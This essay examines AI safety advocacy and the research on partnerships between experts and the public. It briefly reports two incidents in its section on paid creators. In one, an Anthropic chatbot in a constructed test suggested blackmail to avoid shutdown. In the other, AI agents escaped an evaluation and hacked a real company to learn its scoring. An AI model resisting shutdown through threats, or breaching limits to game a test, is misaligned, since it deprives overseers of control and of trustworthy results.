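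The experts' main demand therefore stayed close to the version that AI scientists had already signed elsewhere, which counts against Leicht's prediction. Some of the other principles are also quite specific, such as criminal penalties for executives whose prohibited products target children. But the signatories did not settle who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public buy-in. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the liability and competition provisions would need more work before they could become policy.

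A politician can also support the easier principles and ignore the one on superintelligence. Leicht had warned that a general demand for AI regulation lets legislators choose which regulation to offer. California passed its chatbot law for children almost unanimously in 2026, while the bills to ban superintelligence in London and Washington had not become law. In the coalition's poll, more than eight in ten American voters backed human oversight of AI, and 69% backed prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. Both are large majorities, but the prohibition would require a much more difficult law.

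The wording changed again when the declaration reached a mass audience. Ekō, an online campaigning organisation, invites people to sign it through a petition about billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" who treat the public as test subjects. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) also blames AI for higher energy and healthcare bills. The original declaration names no executives and doesn't mention bills. A conservative who signed the original in New Orleans might not recognise Ekō's version. Someone who signs because of an electricity bill may never read the clause on superintelligence.

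Support in the coalition has run in both directions. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Unions have reason to stay in a coalition that supports their bills as well as asking for their signatures. Although signing a letter is a small commitment, this fits Rogers's view of a movement better than Leicht's.

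A separate Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organisations, which the institute's Anthony Aguirre co-founded, plans campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action". *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of research. Its author respects people who sincerely fear extinction but distrusts organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn it against AI. A group can reasonably test several messages it believes and lead with the most effective one. The objection is much stronger against a group that fears extinction, talks only about household bills, and lets its supporters think bills are the reason it exists.

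### Paying creators and checking their scripts

Safety groups have turned to other people's online video channels mainly because few people watch their own. ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one video ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports these figures and some of the costs. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The institute says it prefers creators who already have a following and want to discuss AI regularly. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, requires that 60% of its fellows' posts during the programme be about AI's effects on society.

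Hank Green, who runs SciShow, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously. His audience therefore heard about the risk from someone they trust who is less worried than his sponsor, ControlAI. This may make him a more credible guide to the debate, but the sponsored episode does not show that he endorses ControlAI's position.

Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. But people who saw only the title would think of a killing. Nobody had died, and the researchers had built the situation to test the model.

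Specialists can catch some distortions before a video appears. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, the French Center for AI Safety says it spent about 20 hours checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles for a video by the YouTuber Ego that got more than 4 million views. Another Manifund proposal describes a programme that turns technical papers into briefs for creators and reviews their work before publication. The proposal lists the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI as partners whose topics the programme distributes. Such reviewers know the subject but also want the video to spread their partners' message, so they have less reason to object to an exaggerated risk than to an error that makes AI look safe. A creator could reduce this problem by also sending the script to a researcher who disagrees with the sponsor.

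The Center for AI Safety's Team Human campaign uses creators to collect signatures for its statement, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The creators include Mark Rober, a former engineer with 83 million YouTube subscribers, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt. The campaign advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but that total counts many people more than once because they subscribe to several channels, and it is not a count of signatures. The center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

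Team Human says that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked governments to make a slowdown possible. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a more conditional request, for help building the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. Team Human's summary is accurate on a careful reading, but it appears under the demand "slow down AI", so a hurried reader will probably assume the employees want a slowdown now.

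The creators also signed for different reasons. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines signed because hundreds of AI models had escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked a real company "just to cheat on their evaluation". That is close to what happened, though the evaluator METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The signatures show a lawmaker that many people want AI to slow down, but not how many of them worry about losing control of it.

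The industry pays creators too. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* reports that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. The money came from Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) identifies it as an offshoot of Leading the Future. Viewers of any paid video, on either side, need to know who funded it and whether the sponsor approved the script, and a label that says only "sponsored" would leave out both.

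### Was Humans First a front for donors?

Humans First started as an attempt to organise conservatives and progressives together. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and lent it money, and two of the center's staff incorporated it in January 2026. At its meeting in a New York church that March, engineers from AI companies sat with neighbours worried about electricity prices. Half an hour into the meeting, the White House adviser David Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. In April the group became a purely conservative organisation led by Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

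Critics on the right called it astroturf, a campaign that wealthy interests organise to look grassroots. Jordan Schachtel made the accusation in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He also advises Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that opposes Humans First. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. Sacks had complained about their "propaganda money" the year before (Fortune, 2025). Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, added that Humans First was using a left-wing network to set up its protests.

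Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First's early funding came from the foundation. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years, that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined, and that she had taken nothing from him.

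Her reply does not explain the loan. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Humans First had not repaid it by summer 2026 and that Kremer declined to say how large it was. (Transformer discloses that it also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.) If Humans First published the size and terms of the loan, its other donors, and any say the center had over its leaders, outsiders could judge how independent it was. They still could not tell from the accounts whether Kremer believes what she says. She says she joined out of concern about chatbots manipulating children.

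Humans First has kept at least one of the experts' demands. In May 2026 more than 60 figures loyal to Trump signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Conservatives who distrust technology companies might want the same rule, though critics could treat the letter as proof that safety donors wrote the agenda. The group's founders had less success keeping the two parties together. Kremer said the left and the right used different language and that her supporters had to trust the people they worked with. In Transformer's view, the accusations about donors also played a significant part in the split.

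Other critics fear that donors make safety groups too gentle with AI companies, and that the money could lead campaigners to avoid proposals that would seriously hurt those companies. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". This criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that donors are behind the loudest demands for a halt, but different donors may have different effects. Full disclosure would help test both accusations.

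### Do data-centre protesters share the experts' concern?

In July 2026 Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched to the site of a planned data centre. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the march, first learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said. The protesters included Republicans, Democrats and people who disliked both parties. The protesters Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

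They had already been fighting the building project at council meetings, so they were evidently not actors in a donor's campaign. But they had come to oppose that project, so Humans First could not fairly cite them as supporters of requiring government approval for new AI models.

The same applies to the local votes of 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A voter could oppose a data centre for any of those reasons while hoping AI will cure cancer, or support one because the town needs the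 tax revenue despite being terrified of superintelligence.

Organisers who want an alliance argue that the concerns have a common cause. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a small group of billionaires and executives building AI with no one able to restrain them. Many residents might accept that description, but it would lead them to demand more accountable owners, and even a well-regulated public body could lose control of an AI system.

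Water use is the issue most likely to make experts uncomfortable in the alliance. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that safety researchers and broader anti-AI groups struggle to agree about it. They may be answering different questions, since a data centre can use a negligible share of a country's water and still strain one town's supply during a drought. An expert could help by finding out how much water the proposed site would use, where it would come from and how much the town has to spare. If the site would use very little, the expert would have to tell allies that one of their best arguments was wrong. Keeping quiet would preserve the alliance for a while, but the expert would lose the credibility that made them useful.

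It is also unclear how much a local victory against a data center slows AI. A company that loses a vote can build in another county, though enough refusals would make computing power scarcer and more expensive. Safety groups want to slow AI, but the residents have won as soon as the company goes elsewhere.

### Confrontation and violence

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most confrontational members can do to its moderate ones. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose supporters blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, as an example of help. The public disliked the tactic and the group itself said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to insulation, which moderate groups then used to win policy changes. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit this way if people see them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts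 that people would see them as separate in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both a movement and the policy organisations.

Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence after the threat that locked down OpenAI's offices in November 2025. In a more serious attack early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' names and addresses. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

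PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". Unlike the safety groups, some people on Instagram, many using their full names, joked about the attack or asked where to support a bail fund.

Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate warnings have not produced the violence one might expect. The suspect fits this argument poorly, because he had already found an organised group that bans illegal activity. But posting 34 messages on a server anyone can join hardly made him a member, and nobody can count the people whom such groups have talked out of violence. The climate comparison is imperfect, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years may feel more desperate than someone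 worried about climate harm at the end of the century.

Groups have some control over their own language. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. If Leicht is right, moderates need to separate themselves this quickly. Yet in 2026 Sherman and several of the center's staff all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration as individuals, so an opponent could still link them.

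There is no clear sign that the April attack set back AI legislation. California passed its chatbot law less than five months later, and members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence that September. Some politicians may have become warier of meeting campaigners, but that would be hard to detect from outside.

### The 2026 midterms

American voters were not sharply divided by party on AI before the elections. In a 2025 Pew poll, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Politicians and donors were more divided, because several investors who opposed regulation had advised Trump. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

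The industry's super PACs adapted their advertising to each party. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as having "fought back against MAGA", while another praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), an advertisement for Gober from a group in the Leading the Future network did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would help to "defeat China". Its sponsors apparently thought party loyalty would win more votes than their views on regulation.

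Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well. This record is hard to interpret because any group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well, whatever its position on AI. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills blamed on data centres. Leicht expected these concerns to displace loss of control, while Sherman and McCoy wanted to start from them.

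De Simone wants to avoid the partisan split that happened over climate change "at all costs", and the new Congress could make that harder. Transformer judges that strong AI legislation is now much more likely to pass, but it would still need Trump's signature. If Democrats write a bill and he vetoes it, voters who had not taken a party line on AI may start to do so. Conservative groups such as Humans First would then matter more than their size suggests, because Republicans in Congress would not listen to a coalition of progressives and scientists but might listen to these groups.

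## What does research say makes these partnerships work?

Humans First's left-right alliance broke up for several reasons, and a single case can't show which mattered most. Researchers in environmental policy and public health have compared dozens or hundreds of partnerships and run a few experiments, though very little of this work is about AI.

### Public participation in environmental decisions

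Four American government agencies asked the National Research Council whether involving the public in environmental decisions does any good. *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (Dietz and Stern, 2008), the council's review, found that more participation was associated, on average, with better decisions, more legitimacy with the people affected, and a greater ability among everyone involved to handle the next decision. It found little sign that legitimacy came at the expense of quality, though critics had thought participation slowed decisions and made them worse because many participants did not know the science.

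In the largest study covered by *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford rated 239 cases. They considered fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings highly successful, compared with over 90% of the negotiations and mediations. But negotiators sometimes reached agreement by leaving people out or avoiding difficult issues, so the result could look better to them than to everyone else.

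Another study compared eight nuclear-weapons sites where residents advised the Department of Energy on the clean-up. The two advisory boards that had their own technical committees and met for two days at a time did best on every measure. Four boards that also had technical committees but met for only three or four hours a month did moderately well. The two boards with neither committees nor long meetings came at or near the bottom. The long meetings may have helped, or the best boards may have had keener members to begin with.

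In one of the few true experiments, Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator that NASA planned to use in space. He told some that experts had planned the mission, and others that the public had contributed as much as the experts. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the generator's risks similarly. People may therefore accept a decision they had no part in more readily because they believe the public took part, even if participation did nothing to improve it. An AI company could exploit this by advertising a consultation that it had ignored. The reviewers warned that some agencies had used participation to divert critics into harmless activities, and that empty consultations increase distrust.

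Most of the other evidence comes from participants' own ratings, and someone who enjoyed the meetings may also rate the decision highly. The results were less encouraging when researchers looked at what people did. Participants in 14 federal rule-makings rated the negotiated ones higher on 13 of 15 measures, but the negotiated rules ended up in court as often as the others. People in 20 estuaries with participatory planning reported more trust and agreement than people in 10 without it, yet they cooperated less in practice, although the 20 may have had harder problems. The reviewers acknowledged that people who study participation may be biased in its favour.

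They attributed much of the difference between good and bad results to how organisers ran the process and whether it suited the situation. They advised agencies to say at the start how they would use the public's contributions, provide enough staff and money, and involve people early enough to affect the decision. People affected should help define the problem, which officials in Woburn had not let residents do. Organisers should be open about scientific assumptions and uncertainties, and revisit their conclusions when new information arrives. They should also ask outside experts who are "credible to the parties involved" to check the official analysis, according to the press release *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008).

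This advice is sensible, but less certain than you might expect from the number of studies. The National Academies' reviewers conceded that there is no established theory of which features of a situation matter, or how.

### Sharing control of health research

In participatory health research, scientists work with the people who have a health problem or would have to act on the findings. Jagosh, Macaulay and colleagues (2012) screened 7,167 abstracts and studied 23 partnerships through 276 publications. They included only partnerships in which community members shared control throughout, from choosing the questions to using the results.

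These partnerships often designed research that suited local customs and practical constraints, and found it easier to recruit participants. Some survived gaps in funding or started unplanned projects. Arguments between partners could also be useful if they led to negotiation. None of these benefits was guaranteed, and the reviewers also found examples of failure.

In their account, each stage of a partnership changes the conditions for the next. If researchers share control early and keep their word, community members trust them more, so the next project is easier to start. To explore this further, the team interviewed 24 people from 11 of the partnerships for *A realist evaluation of community-based participatory research* (Jagosh, Bush and colleagues, 2015). One doctor had attended a community group's meetings for three years during her training, when she had nothing to offer it. Once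 she qualified, the group's director called a sister agency that worked on asthma and vouched for her. The agency welcomed her immediately, an example of what the researchers call "trust by proxy".

Another researcher thought one partnership was strong because residents had arrived with "earned scepticism" from previous dealings with academics. They negotiated, and the partners came to trust each other on fair terms. Residents of a second neighbourhood had no such experience and were delighted to meet the academics, and the researcher worried that someone less scrupulous could take advantage of them. AI campaigners who are thrilled to get a reply from a famous scientist are more like the second group of residents.

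Partners also had to maintain trust. An academic in a long-standing partnership said that "every time a resource decision is made, trust comes up".

The review is better at explaining how shared control can help than at showing how often it does. It did not compare these partnerships with ones in which the scientists kept control. According to *Critical reflections on realist review* (Jagosh, Pluye and colleagues, 2014), the team did not grade the quality of the studies' methods and could not link participation to final results such as the number of women screened for cancer. The team also dropped partnerships whose authors did not reply to its request for documents. Three of the 23 partnerships had ended by the time of the interviews, and the team interviewed no one from those three. A partnership that collapsed in its first year would probably not have published enough to be included.

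### The Los Angeles barbershop trial

The strongest experiment on a partnership between specialists and trusted local people is about blood pressure. Black men have the highest rate of death from high blood pressure in the United States, and they see doctors less often than Black women do. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 regular customers of 52 Black-owned barbershops in Los Angeles County, all with a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of at least 140 millimetres of mercury.

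The researchers randomly assigned whole shops, because customers in the same shop might influence each other. In 28 shops, barbers encouraged the men to meet a pharmacist who visited the shop and could prescribe drugs there under an agreement with a doctor. In the other 24, barbers encouraged the men to live more healthily and see a doctor. The two groups' results were very different after six months.

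| | Barber and pharmacist | Barber only |
|---|---|---|
| Average systolic pressure at the start | 152.8 | 154.6 |
| Average systolic pressure after six months | 125.8 | 145.4 |
| Men who reached a reading below 130/80 | 63.6% | 11.7% |
| Men taking blood-pressure drugs at the start | 55% | 53% |
| Men taking them after six months | 100% | 63% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Victor and colleagues estimated that the pharmacists lowered systolic pressure by an extra 21.6 points (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 28.4). The benefit was still present at 12 months, according to *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants*.

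This trial doesn't prove that trusted messengers work, because both groups had barbers. It tested the effect of adding a pharmacist. To measure what the barbers contributed, researchers would also need a group of men who met the same pharmacists somewhere else, without a barber's encouragement. The barbers also did less than planned. They checked blood pressure in only 6 of the 28 shops with pharmacists, so the pharmacists took over the job and saw each man seven times on average. The pharmacists also gave the men $25 a visit towards the cost of drugs and travel.

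Other trials suggest what each partner contributed. In an earlier trial by Victor's team, barbers measured blood pressure and urged men with high readings to see a doctor. This lowered systolic pressure by only 2.5 points more than handing out leaflets did. The review *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes* reports that, among the men with high readings, those whose barbers sent them to a hypertension specialist improved significantly, while those sent to an ordinary doctor did not. In other trials, pharmacists working in ordinary clinics lowered systolic pressure by about 7 points. These two reductions add up to less than half of the 21.6 points in the Los Angeles trial, so the barber and the pharmacist may have achieved more together than they would have separately. However, the Los Angeles pharmacists may also have prescribed more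 effective drugs than those in the other trials, which would explain some of the gap.

Most likely, barbers helped bring the men to treatment, and the treatment lowered their blood pressure. Repeating this elsewhere would require pharmacists as well as willing barbers. By 2024 nobody had extended the model to everyday use, according to *Finding Optimal Locations for Implementing Innovative Hypertension Management Approaches*.

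### Two examples from climate campaigning

Climate Outreach, a British charity, tries to organise trusted messengers across a whole country. It surveys the public and groups people by their values rather than by age or income. Its research on Britain, which began with a survey of more than 10,000 people, divides the public into seven groups. The charity works out which messages suit each group and whom that group trusts, then trains those messengers and gives its materials away. It avoids siding with any political party, so organisations that would not take advice from a campaign group can use its work.

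Some prominent organisations have sought the charity's advice. Climate Visuals (2022), its photography programme, describes how the Guardian's picture editors asked for advice on showing the climate emergency. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also asked for help before launching its report on 1.5°C of warming. This is good evidence that communicators wanted the advice, but it doesn't show that readers understood climate change better or did anything about it.

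*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a partnership between Extinction Rebellion and researchers at the London School of Economics that showed climate advertisements to 350,000 Facebook users. The activists had already scheduled talks in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The researchers first asked people in the movement how they reached the public, then designed an experiment around the talks. For a week before each talk, Facebook showed advertisements to people living within 30 kilometres. Each advertisement either made a polite request or urged people not to stand idly by, and pictured flooding, a protest or a diverse group of participants.

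The message urging people to act worked best beside a picture of flooding. In an interview for her university, *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026), the lead researcher suggested that a gentle invitation beside a picture of a disaster makes people doubt the urgency.

The researchers measured clicks on a link to register interest in a talk. *Currently reading Shreedhar et al.* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that the most successful advertisement got about 2% of people to click in one city and about 1.5% in the other two. The best combination differed between cities. The researchers could not tell how many people came to a talk, and some may have clicked out of curiosity or dislike.

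A larger American experiment seems to conflict with the Facebook trial. Researchers gave 31,324 people one of 17 short exercises, then offered them the chance to write to politicians, donate or sign up for newsletters. The message that collective action had worked before and would make people feel good was the most consistently effective, while one about guilt had no significant effect, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). One of the researchers concluded that frightening people does not produce collective action. But the Facebook advertisements gave people an event to attend as well as a reason to worry, and the two experiments measured different actions. An AI group could easily run its own version of the Facebook trial before a public meeting, and improve on it by counting who turned up.

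### An equivalent for AI

In 2026 Ben Matthews, who co-founded a marketing agency for non-profits, proposed that AI safety should have its own version of Climate Outreach. The proposal led to Common Signals, which aims to serve both people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. It plans to survey about 2,000 American adults, group them by values, and test which messages change each group's understanding of AI and which messengers each group trusts. It would publish everything for free and later train messengers.

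This would fill a gap, because the main experiments on AI messages have not compared messengers, but it is still only a plan. Matthews was seeking $58,000, or $12,000 for a smaller version, and his Manifund page showed no bids. He says he is not an AI safety insider and has never run a national survey organisation, and he intends to hire a specialist for the analysis. He expects modest effects on opinion and would publish the results even if they showed no useful differences between groups.

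Others have already done some of this work. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social problems, tested explanations, metaphors, issues and values for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Its toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends starting from the idea that everyone deserves fair treatment. It then recommends giving an example, such as software that helps decide who gets housing, and explaining what data the software uses, how existing inequality affects that data, and who gets hurt. This advice is useful for a tenants' group but would need a lot of adapting for a talk about loss of control. Karen Maria Alston, a communications specialist in Washington, founded Hokmah to build a network of trusted messengers on AI for religious, working-class and rural communities.

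Common Signals may find it harder to be neutral than Climate Outreach did. It promises to take no position, but it also hopes that better public understanding will make AI regulation easier to pass. People who oppose most AI regulation would not consider that neutral. Climate Outreach could avoid party politics and still rely on a broad scientific consensus that people are warming the planet. AI researchers have no similar consensus on extinction risk, so a neutral toolkit would also have to help messengers explain why some experts are unconvinced.

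### Which conditions carry over to AI?

The advice about running a partnership applies whether or not experts agree about the risk. For example, a church and a computer scientist can decide before a campaign starts who chooses the questions, who checks the leaflet, and what happens if they disagree about it. They can also agree to change the leaflet when the evidence changes. This is especially important for AI because a claim about what models can do may be out of date within months.

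Lay people's contributions will depend on the AI risk being discussed. The 2008 reviewers thought residents improved environmental decisions partly because they knew local conditions. Nurses similarly know how a hospital uses its software, and parents know how their children use chatbots. Nobody has such knowledge about losing control of AI, but a partnership can still learn from its lay members which questions people want answered and how much risk they would accept.

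Independent review is harder when the experts disagree. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) observes that people often argue more about the moral and social implications of science than about the findings, but on loss of control of AI they argue about both. Reviewers whom both sides respect could still check whether a leaflet describes an experiment accurately and represents its critics fairly, but a campaign should not imply that they had confirmed a 10% chance of extinction, because they could not do that.

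International assessments of climate change and the ozone layer are probably the closest precedent in the 2008 review, because they also dealt with uncertain future dangers. Ronald Mitchell and colleagues found that an assessment's influence depended on whether its audience considered it scientifically credible, relevant and legitimate. Assessments that involved the people who would use them generally had more influence. But some lost credibility by going beyond what the science could support in order to be relevant. A campaigner would make the same mistake by giving a politician a date for superintelligence because the politician wants one.

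The health partnerships built trust over years, and people who expect dangerous AI soon may feel they can't wait that long. Working through a church or union is faster because members already trust its leaders. But a pastor who predicts extinction risks losing the congregation's trust over a disputed forecast, whereas a barber in Los Angeles was recommending treatment that doctors agree lowers blood pressure. Saying that experts disagree would reduce that risk, though it might also weaken the warning.

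The barbershop trial also suggests offering help on the spot. Volunteers at a talk on voice-cloning fraud could help each family choose a code word before leaving. At a talk on losing control of AI, they could help people write to their representatives, but nobody could measure whether the letters made a catastrophe less likely. Researchers could randomly assign towns to receive the talk now or later, then check whether people in the first group had sent more letters and could better explain what the experts disagree about.
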